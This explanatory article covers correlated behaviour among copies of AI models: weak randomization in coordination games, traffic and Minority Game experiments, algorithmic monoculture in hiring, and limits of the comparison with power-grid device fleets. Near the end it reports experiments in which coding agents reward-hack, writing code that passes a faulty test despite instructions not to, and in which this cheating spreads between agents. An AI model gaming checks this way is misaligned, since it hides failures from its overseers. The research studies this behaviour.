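Telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself had little effect. When the copies were rewarded for choosing differently, it reduced how often their choices matched by only about 2 percentage points. The models mentioned the copy in their reasoning and more often discussed randomizing. But this information does not distinguish one copy from the other, because both receive it and can draw the same conclusion from it.

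Asking each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then draw one at random helped more. Copies that did this matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models when they were only told to differ. The models could therefore produce plenty of possible answers. Their draws were still uneven, since uniform draws from a list of 100 would match only 1% of the time, although some questions, such as the one about months, have far fewer answers.

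### Why models are poor at random choices

Language models pick their words partly at random, but their probabilities can be far from those a task requires. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked models to flip a coin. Llama 3 output "heads" in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-4 output "heads" 89% of the time at a temperature of 1, so two copies would give the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for fair flips.

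People also tend to start with heads, but usually less strongly. In longer sequences, most of the models switched between heads and tails too often, as people do. Raising the temperature weakened these patterns without removing them. Van Koevering and Kleinberg therefore recommend taking random numbers from an outside generator.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Each of the three models tested had one server it almost never inspected. An attacker who knew this and targeted that server would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a patrol that chose evenly.

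Part of the bias may come from the later stages of training, which turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, two models gave the digits much more even probabilities before those stages than after.

Choosing with unequal probabilities is even harder for models. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 answers.

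This would matter in the earlier example of cars that can charge in either of two hours. The lowest peak, 35 GW, requires five-sixths of the charging in the first hour. If an operator told every car's AI agent to choose the first hour with probability five-sixths, agents like these would nearly all choose it, and demand would return to 36 GW.

Random numbers from outside the model largely solve this problem. With access to a random number generator, the three models' average error in Foster's test fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 2 and 3, about what chance alone would produce. In the charging example, an error of 3 points would shift only 0.18 GW between the two hours. (A random delay imposed from outside works on the same principle.)

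The copies must also receive different numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code to draw random numbers, separate runs kept producing the same results, probably because the computing environment started its generator from the same point every time. Telling the models to start the generator from the current time helped, but copies that ran at almost the same moment could still favor the same numbers because their clock readings were so close.

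A model may also leave the generator unused. In another of Foster's tests, models played a game in which an opponent can exploit predictable choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash requested a random number for every decision when the prizes were balanced, but for only 38% of decisions when one prize was much larger than the others.

### Fifty copies and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested copies in a repeated traffic game. Each day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. The travel time in minutes was

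travel time = 20 + 80 × share of drivers on that road

Every driver takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, and the average is 60.8 minutes if each tosses a coin. Each copy saw its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the daily traffic report.

| Traffic report | Average travel time | What the copies did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day |
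| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | Swung between the roads, less widely over time |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

The warning had the same effect as a shared forecast in the El Farol problem. The copies expected other drivers to switch to the emptier road, so almost none of the copies switched. By switching, a single copy could have cut its travel time from about 95 minutes to 26, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs.

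Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, both with yesterday's times and with the warning. Some people usually took the road that had been emptier, others usually avoided it, and they kept these habits throughout the game. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that this variety may explain the balance, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. The copies had no comparable variety. Under the warning, 98 of 100 copies chose the emptier road less than a tenth of the time.

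The warning had a smaller effect in the same direction on other models, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But reasoning does not reliably help. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes even without the warning, when the report only named the less crowded road.

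Giving the copies different information worked better. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 71 minutes when every copy received yesterday's times and 95 minutes when every copy received the warning. When 5 copies received the warning and 15 received the times, the average was 65 minutes, because the two groups tended to choose different roads.

When people and copies shared the roads, people learned to take the road the copies avoided. With 15 copies and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the copies 80. If real drivers let AI agents choose their routes, they could end up with slower journeys than drivers who chose for themselves.

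### When the better model becomes common

In the Minority Game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang derived from the El Farol problem in 1997, an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides. Those on the less crowded side gain a point, and the others lose one. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the game with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

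A single Pro agent did slightly better than the weaker agents, although the difference could have been due to chance. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did clearly worse than the weaker agents. This is partly because six of the 11 players make a majority, so if all six choose the same side, they lose, however well they have predicted the others.

The Pro agents were far from unanimous, but when there were six of them, the correlation of about 0.25 between their choices was enough to remove their advantage. When all 11 agents used Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, while players tossing coins would have lost about 0.25 points.

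Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number. This lowered the correlation among Pro agents at two of the three group sizes but did not restore their advantage. Few of the agents' choices followed the number, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if they used it consistently. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, with one to three runs of each version.

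Some models can choose differently from their copies in simpler games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single round against a copy of themselves. In games that rewarded different choices, several small models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best, well above what independent random choices would achieve. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have let them take different roles without randomizing.

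## One model screening many applicants

Copies of one model that screen people can do harm even if they act months apart, whereas copies that crowd the same road do harm by acting at the same time. Suppose many employers use a model that wrongly treats a career break as a sign of unreliability. In March, one employer rejects an applicant who has taken a career break, and in June another rejects her for the same reason. Spreading the decisions over time, which helps with car chargers, would not help her.

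Automated screening is already common. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use it.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Employers can end up with worse hires by adopting a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgment, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself, making errors unrelated to the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

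Suppose there are three candidates, worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. (The figures use the Mallows model, one of those in the paper. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for the firms and 2.15 for the algorithm.)

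| Ranking used by both firms | First hire | Second hire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | $14,286 | $10,544 | $12,415 |
| The shared algorithm | $14,661 | $10,000 | $12,330 |

The algorithm improves the first hire by $375 but makes the second worse by $544. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list that may already have proved wrong. If it used its own ranking instead, it would assess the remaining candidates independently and sometimes find a good one the first firm overlooked.

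A firm that went back to its own ranking while the other kept the algorithm would lower its average to $12,305. If neither firm used the algorithm, either could raise its average to $12,721 by adopting it. Both therefore adopt it and end up with less than they had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own rankings and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking, because an independent opinion is more useful when hiring second. At some level of accuracy, the firm becomes indifferent between the two. But a firm using its own ranking would do better if its rival did the same, because the rival's own ranking is less accurate than the algorithm and would leave more good candidates behind.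 Both firms would therefore gain by dropping the algorithm together. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly more, which is enough to make each firm strictly prefer the algorithm.

The proof requires two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its runner-up. The firm that hires second must also benefit when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of ranking errors do not. Under one of these models, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one of the paper's examples with 15 candidates, sharing is slightly better.

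The loss is also usually small. It is 0.7% in the three-candidate example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In the three-candidate case, the paradox arises only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm has reason to keep its own ranking, and above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to improve the hires overall.

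*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their own ranking methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that hiring can improve greatly when firms that share a ranking algorithm take their competitors into account instead of simply following its recommendation.

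### Two firms reading the same evidence

Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the downside of similar assessments with a larger labor market. Half of the job seekers are highly productive. Two firms each have enough jobs for a quarter of them all, and everyone applies to both. Each firm's AI agent scores applicants by reading either their CVs or their cover letters. The score is 1 for a productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. CVs and letters are equally informative, but the errors in CV scores are unrelated to the errors in letter scores.

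If both agents read the CVs, they give every applicant the same score, and 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one agent reads the CVs and the other reads the letters, the share is 73%.

The improvement comes from firms competing less for the same people. With identical scores, both firms have to make offers to the same half of the applicants, because many of those applicants will choose the other firm. Their offers overlap less when they use different evidence, so each firm can fill its jobs by making offers to only about 31% of applicants and can require a higher score. The share of productive applicants left without a job falls from 31% to 27%, although the number of jobs is the same.

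The agents have to choose different evidence to get this benefit, and copies of one model are often bad at that. An employer could solve this by telling its agent what to read, but it would need to know what the other employer's agent was reading.

### The same people rejected repeatedly

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It analyzes about 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, it finds that the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce.

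The study also found that Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment discrimination standards. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%.

elmerdata, in the blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, summarizes further results from the study. The vendor, pymetrics, used 42 of its models to screen for more than one company, so some applicants met exactly the same model again. To reduce the chance of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. But when the researchers scored 939 applicants with all 495 applicable models, no applicant failed every one. Even the least successful applicants could therefore have passed somewhere if they had applied widely enough.

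These results show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many rejections were mistakes. Someone poorly suited to a type of work would also fail repeatedly under accurate, independent screening. The vendor tested applicants with games instead of reviewing their résumés, so the figures may not apply to language models that read applications.

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect depends on which components the systems share. In *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), systems trained on the same data reliably gave the same people bad outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, and varied with how developers adapted it.

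### Different language models with the same wrong answer

Employers that choose different language models may still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. It considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers does not count as a shared error.

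| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for differences in accuracy and other characteristics. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often. Ross and colleagues, who studied only seven models, had found a similar link between capability and agreement but no clear effect of company.

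Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate résumés for real job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms were filling the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

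More accurate models do not always fail more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 recent models on everyday questions that contain a misleading cue. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models with downloadable weights, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. The test covers one narrow kind of mistake, but it shows that the pattern Kim and colleagues found can vary with the task.

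### Shared errors or hard questions

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones, a test contains equal numbers of both, and the models' failures are uncorrelated within each group. Each model fails on 40% of the questions overall, and both fail on 25%, because their failures are concentrated on the hard questions. If their failures were unrelated across the whole test, both would fail on only 16%. The correlation between their results over the whole test is 0.375.

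By the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers, a large population of such models would count as fewer than three, even though none of them shares a flaw with another. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much of the measured similarity between language models might arise this way. They used a standard method from educational testing:

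chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Any correlation left after subtracting these predicted probabilities from the actual results is a possible sign of monoculture.

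Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the estimated correlations on the same two question sets that Kim and colleagues used, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure did not account for some questions being harder than others or for some wrong answers being closer to correct.

But the adjustment can hide real monoculture. Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is for a language model, so researchers estimate difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same false belief, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the correlation the belief caused. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear correlated. As the researchers added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike, because the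 added models could answer some of the questions that all the OpenAI models missed.

Statistics alone cannot settle whether agreement between models reflects monoculture. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement, a flexible enough definition of difficulty makes the models look independent. They advise researchers to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement to expect, include a diverse set of models, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. In their own analysis, Hugging Face models still formed two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their skills, which suggests some real monoculture. They could not tell whether the same was true of the HELM models.

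Models can also share errors on numerical questions, where difficulty alone would not push their errors in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities and found that they tended to overestimate or underestimate the same ones. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation, but similar training text or misleading questions could have caused it.

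The cause may not matter to a rejected applicant, but it affects the remedy. If several models make the same mistake about career breaks, an employer could use a model that doesn't make it. If an applicant's work history is hard for any model to judge from a résumé, the employer needs better information, such as a work sample or an interview.

### Why monoculture may not exclude more people

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture, in which employers share one algorithm, is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also coauthored the 2021 proof that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse. They compare monoculture with polyculture, in which employers use different algorithms.

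The central argument is that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, ten people go without, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm that uses the shared ranking cannot hire someone who has already taken another job, so it moves down the list and may hire someone another firm passed over. Car chargers face no such limit, since thousands of them can choose the same hour.

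The simulation in which 75% of applicants got no interview leaves this out, because each firm interviewed the same number of people whether or not other firms were interviewing them too. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm had one job and each applicant could accept only one. When all the firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs at firms they liked better, because an applicant one firm wanted usually had offers from others too. Firms got the best hires when they used recent models from different companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random.

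Critics also worry that monoculture could shut out an entire racial or other social group, since one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 algorithms that all share the same bias. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can also shut people out, even if no firm ranks them last. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job despite ranking second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again. Which system is more likely to exclude a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are, and a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination.

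Hedden and Raghavan also respond to another argument, made by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who coauthored both studies of repeated rejection. Creel argues that people whom every algorithm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would give more of them a chance, which Creel defines as having a human consider their application. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is often worth little to people who still do not get the job. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified.

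The fixed number of jobs is a strong reason to doubt that monoculture raises unemployment, but the wrong people can still lose out. In the example from Ballestero and colleagues, the number of jobs stays the same, but more productive applicants go without one when firms read the same evidence. A fixed total also does little to help someone who spends a year applying to employers that all use the same faulty model.

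Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real markets may also leave jobs unfilled if firms pursue the same few candidates. Some decisions have no fixed number of places, as in their example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. Automated fraud checks are a more serious case, because banks that share a faulty one could all refuse the same honest customer without accepting anyone else instead.

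### Effort, gaming and lost information

A shared algorithm could also leave people with little power to improve their prospects, since applying elsewhere would bring the same result. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. They also note that polyculture gives an advantage to people who can send many applications. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which applicants who applied to 30 firms instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model.

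Monoculture might instead give applicants too much power by letting them concentrate on fooling a single algorithm. In one model that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, gaming works best when there is only one test to beat. But under polyculture, an applicant could still pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging the scores of several algorithms into one shared score would make gaming less worthwhile, because a trick that fools one algorithm may barely change the average. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that concerns about effort and gaming do not clearly favor either monoculture or polyculture.

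Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. When firms assess candidates separately, they have more information between them than any one algorithm uses. In their simulation of 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. Firms did slightly better still when they all used the average of those independent estimates. This was also monoculture, since every firm used the same scores, but each decision drew on all the available information.

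Combining estimates in this way may be impractical, because someone would first have to collect the separate assessments, which could cost as much as letting each firm decide for itself. The benefit also depends on the estimates having different errors. Hedden and Raghavan note that real algorithms often make similar errors, which reduces the advantage of polyculture. This also reduces the benefit of averaging, so averaging is a weaker defense of monoculture than it first appears.

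The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few people hired from an unfamiliar background happen to perform badly, the system may stop recommending similar candidates, and then it collects no evidence that could correct its estimate of them. Separate systems are less likely to all get the same misleading early results. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that shares all its information.

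Hiring forces some experimentation, because firms cannot all employ the same person. Even so, in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that began with different information hired better people than firms that began with the same information. Firms that pooled all the different information at the start did better than either group. Hedden and Raghavan add that large online platforms already show some less certain options to learn about them. Their defense is therefore strongest for a shared system that combines many sources and keeps experimenting, and weaker for employers that all adopt the same ready-made model.

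### Learning several models from one dataset

Training several models on the same data may achieve little if variety is useful because it brings in separate information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when training several models this way can reduce the chance that they all misjudge the same person. Suppose a training method misjudges a particular applicant 20% of the time. If three employers use copies of one trained model, the chance that all three are wrong is still 20%. If each trains its own model on separate data, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

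Training more models does not help when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose unusual qualifications are a sign of ability. The chance that a random training set contains nobody from that group is 37% with 1,000 records, 5% with 3,000 and 0.7% with 5,000. If the group is missing, all the models may reject its members. Cohen and colleagues proved that in cases like this, no training method can avoid the need for more data. Each tenfold reduction in the risk of a shared error requires roughly the same number of additional records.

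Some errors come from the random choices made during training instead, and then retraining on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for *replicable* methods, which usually make the same prediction about a person when trained on different data with the same random choices. The result of such a method depends mainly on the random choices, so each new set of them gives the applicant another chance. The probability that all k models are wrong is then at most

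(2q + √ρ)^k

Here q is the chance that one model is wrong about the person, which must be below one half, and ρ is the chance that the prediction changes with the data. With q = 10%, ρ = 1% and three models, the limit is 2.7%, compared with 10% for three copies of one model. The limit holds for at least 90% of possible training sets. But replicable methods need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting a large dataset among the models is usually more efficient.

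Employers can lose part of this benefit if they all build on the same foundation model. Suppose systems built on half of all possible foundation models have a 40% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and systems built on the other half never misjudge that applicant. If three employers adapt different, randomly chosen foundation models using separate data, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If they all adapt the same randomly chosen model, still using separate data, the chance is half of 0.4³, or 3.2%, which is four times as high.

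## Where the comparison with device fleets breaks down

Copies of an AI model that trade shares are much like car chargers, because they compete for something limited at the same moment. Copies that screen job applicants are much less like chargers. The table compares devices on a power grid with these two uses of AI.

| | Grid devices | AI traders | AI job screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds up | Power | Orders for the same shares | Rejections of the same person |
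| Source of the harm | Acting at once | Acting at once, or a false belief | A wrong decision |
| Effect of a delay | Demand returns later | Selling often returns later | The decision stays wrong |
| How to learn the policy | Read the rule | Sample the model | Sample the model |
| Inputs | A few measurements | Prices, news and client histories | A different application each time |
| Oversight | One operator with reserves | Exchanges that can halt trading | Usually nobody sees the total |
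| Observing one another | Through frequency, voltage or price | Through prices, sometimes messages | Rarely |

### What adds up

A transformer carries the sum of the loads connected to it, and the strain on it can grow faster than that sum. At a fixed voltage, the heat in a cable is proportional to the square of the power it carries. In the earlier example, 100,000 car chargers draw a steady load of near 70 MW if they run independently, but 700 MW for a tenth of the time if they all run together. The average load is the same, but the average heat is ten times as high, because 0.1 × 700² is ten times 70².

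Most AI outputs do not combine into a load on a shared system, as the power demand of devices does. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of loan applications. Out of 100,000 applications, it will wrongly refuse 1,000 on average, whether its errors are independent or all come from one shared flaw. Correlation makes the number less certain without changing its average. It raises the expected harm only if each additional wrong refusal does more damage than the one before, as each additional megawatt does on an overloaded line.

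In hiring, rejections add up separately for each applicant. Ten rejections can leave one person without work, which is worse than ten people each losing one of several chances. The relevant decisions are therefore those made for the few employers one person applies to, not all of the millions the model makes.

### Wrong timing or a wrong decision

A charger running at 1 a.m. is harmless by itself. The harm comes from thousands running at the same time, so spreading them out removes it. But if a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, each recommendation is wrong even if they are spread over a week.

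Delay still helps if someone is checking, but only by giving them time to prevent harm. If copies would make 10,000 faulty decisions over ten days and a reviewer notices and stops them after one day, about 1,000 people are affected instead of 10,000.

A device's measurement error can pass by itself, but an AI model's false belief usually lasts until someone corrects it. The Californian inverters that misread the grid frequency in 2016 needed only to wait five seconds for the distortion in their measurements to pass.

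### What happens to postponed actions

If a utility switches off a water heater for an hour, the tank cools, and the heater later uses most of the energy it missed to reheat the water. An operator who cuts demand by 10 MW for an hour should therefore expect almost 10 MWh of extra demand afterwards. Similarly, a heater that runs early runs less later.

Nothing similar balances out a refused loan. The applicant may try another bank, borrow from a relative or give up. If the other bank uses a copy of the same model, it may well refuse too. Likewise, an agent that has sent misleading messages to 1,000 customers cannot undo the damage by sending fewer the next day.

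Computing jobs behave more like water heaters, because demand that is interrupted can come back later. If 1,000 agents each send one request a minute and the service fails for ten minutes, 10,000 requests may be waiting when it recovers. Forced selling can also come back. In October 1987, portfolio insurers resumed selling after a trading halt.

### Reading a rule and sampling a model

German engineers could predict what hundreds of thousands of solar systems would do at 50.2 Hz because the rule was a single number. An AI model's policy is spread over billions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them how the model will respond to a new input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organizations to treat such models as black boxes.

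An engineer therefore has to run the model on a headline many times and count the results to learn how copies react to it. If none of 100 runs leads to a sale, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 30,000 sales in a fleet of a million copies.

The count also applies only to that headline. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example that an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan". They tested 15 models released over about two years on two sets of tasks and found that reliability, which included handling rephrased instructions, had improved much less than accuracy. The tests predate the strongest current models.

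A readable rule is useful only to people who have access to it. The data centers in Virginia that counted voltage dips followed a simple rule, but NERC learned of it from their owners after 1,500 MW of load had disconnected from the grid.

### Identical weights and different actions

Thermostats in neighboring apartments respond to much the same few measurements, but copies of a language model may have different instructions, documents and conversation histories. These can affect what a copy does as much as its weights do.

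Copies can give different answers even when their inputs are identical. Models usually choose their words partly at random, but their answers can still vary when this randomness is turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ can give 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

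How much copies differ depends on the model and the task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on agents that attempted each task ten times. In 18.8% of tasks, the attempts had diverged by the second step. The share was 50.5% for a Llama model but 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The sequences of actions also varied more on tasks with more steps. Copies are therefore more likely to act alike on a short decision, such as whether to sell, than on a long project.

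Varied wording can hide similar decisions. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents. Adding agents increased the variety of words but did not consistently increase the variety of meanings. To find out how alike copies are, an operator should compare their actions rather than their wording.

### Who watches the total

A grid operator can see an imbalance within seconds. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, tracks area control error, which PJM Inside Lines describes as a measure of the imbalance between sources and uses of power. When data centers disconnected on July 22, 2026, the error went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within a minute, according to figures Wharton presented. The operators knew the size of the surplus and could order power stations to reduce output.

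Stock exchanges have only some of the tools that grid operators have. They see prices live and can halt trading, but they hold no reserve of buyers. They also have no known target like the 60 Hz frequency of North American grids. Nobody knows the correct price of a share, so nobody can tell from a sudden fall whether the sellers are wrong.

Hiring has no common operator and no real-time measure of how applicants fare across employers. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and researchers found repeated rejections by studying millions of past applications. An AI provider may see requests from many customers but often cannot see what those customers' agents do next.

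Oversight is easier when one organization configures and deploys all the agents, the case Reid and colleagues examine. That organization can act as the operator, but it still has to decide which total to measure.

### Common cause and contagion

In most of the earlier cases, the copies acted alike because they shared a policy or a signal, which is a *common cause*. Under *contagion*, agents act alike because they observe one another. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish the failure of all copies of one model on the same input, which can happen without any contact, from conformity, which develops as agents influence each other.

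Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give three possible reasons why two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both seek thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian from jumping only in the first case. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from hidden similarity between friends. The problem is severe for AI copies, which are similar by design, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change what agents see.

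Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 coding agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was instructed not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

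Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this gap may arise because some problems lead to more cheating than others, so teams working on them both see more cheats and commit more. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the record. One accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, which is strong evidence of contagion.

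In the experiments, a sentence in the instructions also acted as a common cause of cheating. Among agents with no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration, and a rejected cheat still demonstrates the method. Warnings from an honest agent worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

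Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

The comparison between 44% and 2% may overstate contagion. About a third of the submissions were for a second problem on which no agent cheated, even next to the planted cheater. The planted cheater also can't explain most of the initial 11%, because only six agents in each network could see its code. Some agents probably started cheating after seeing honest neighbors fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

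The effect of seeing a cheat accepted lasted within a conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen this happen cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other work.

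### Why contagion is harder to forecast

A common cause can make a population's total behavior predictable, as it does for television viewers at half-time, but contagion can make it depend on chance early events. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using populations of copies from 13 models. Each agent had its own persona, chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

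Two random halves of a population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations when agents could not see earlier choices. But separate groups of 720 copies ended up with different favorites when agents could see how many recommendations each song had. For all 13 models, in groups that saw the songs listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ones better than the choices of agents acting alone did.

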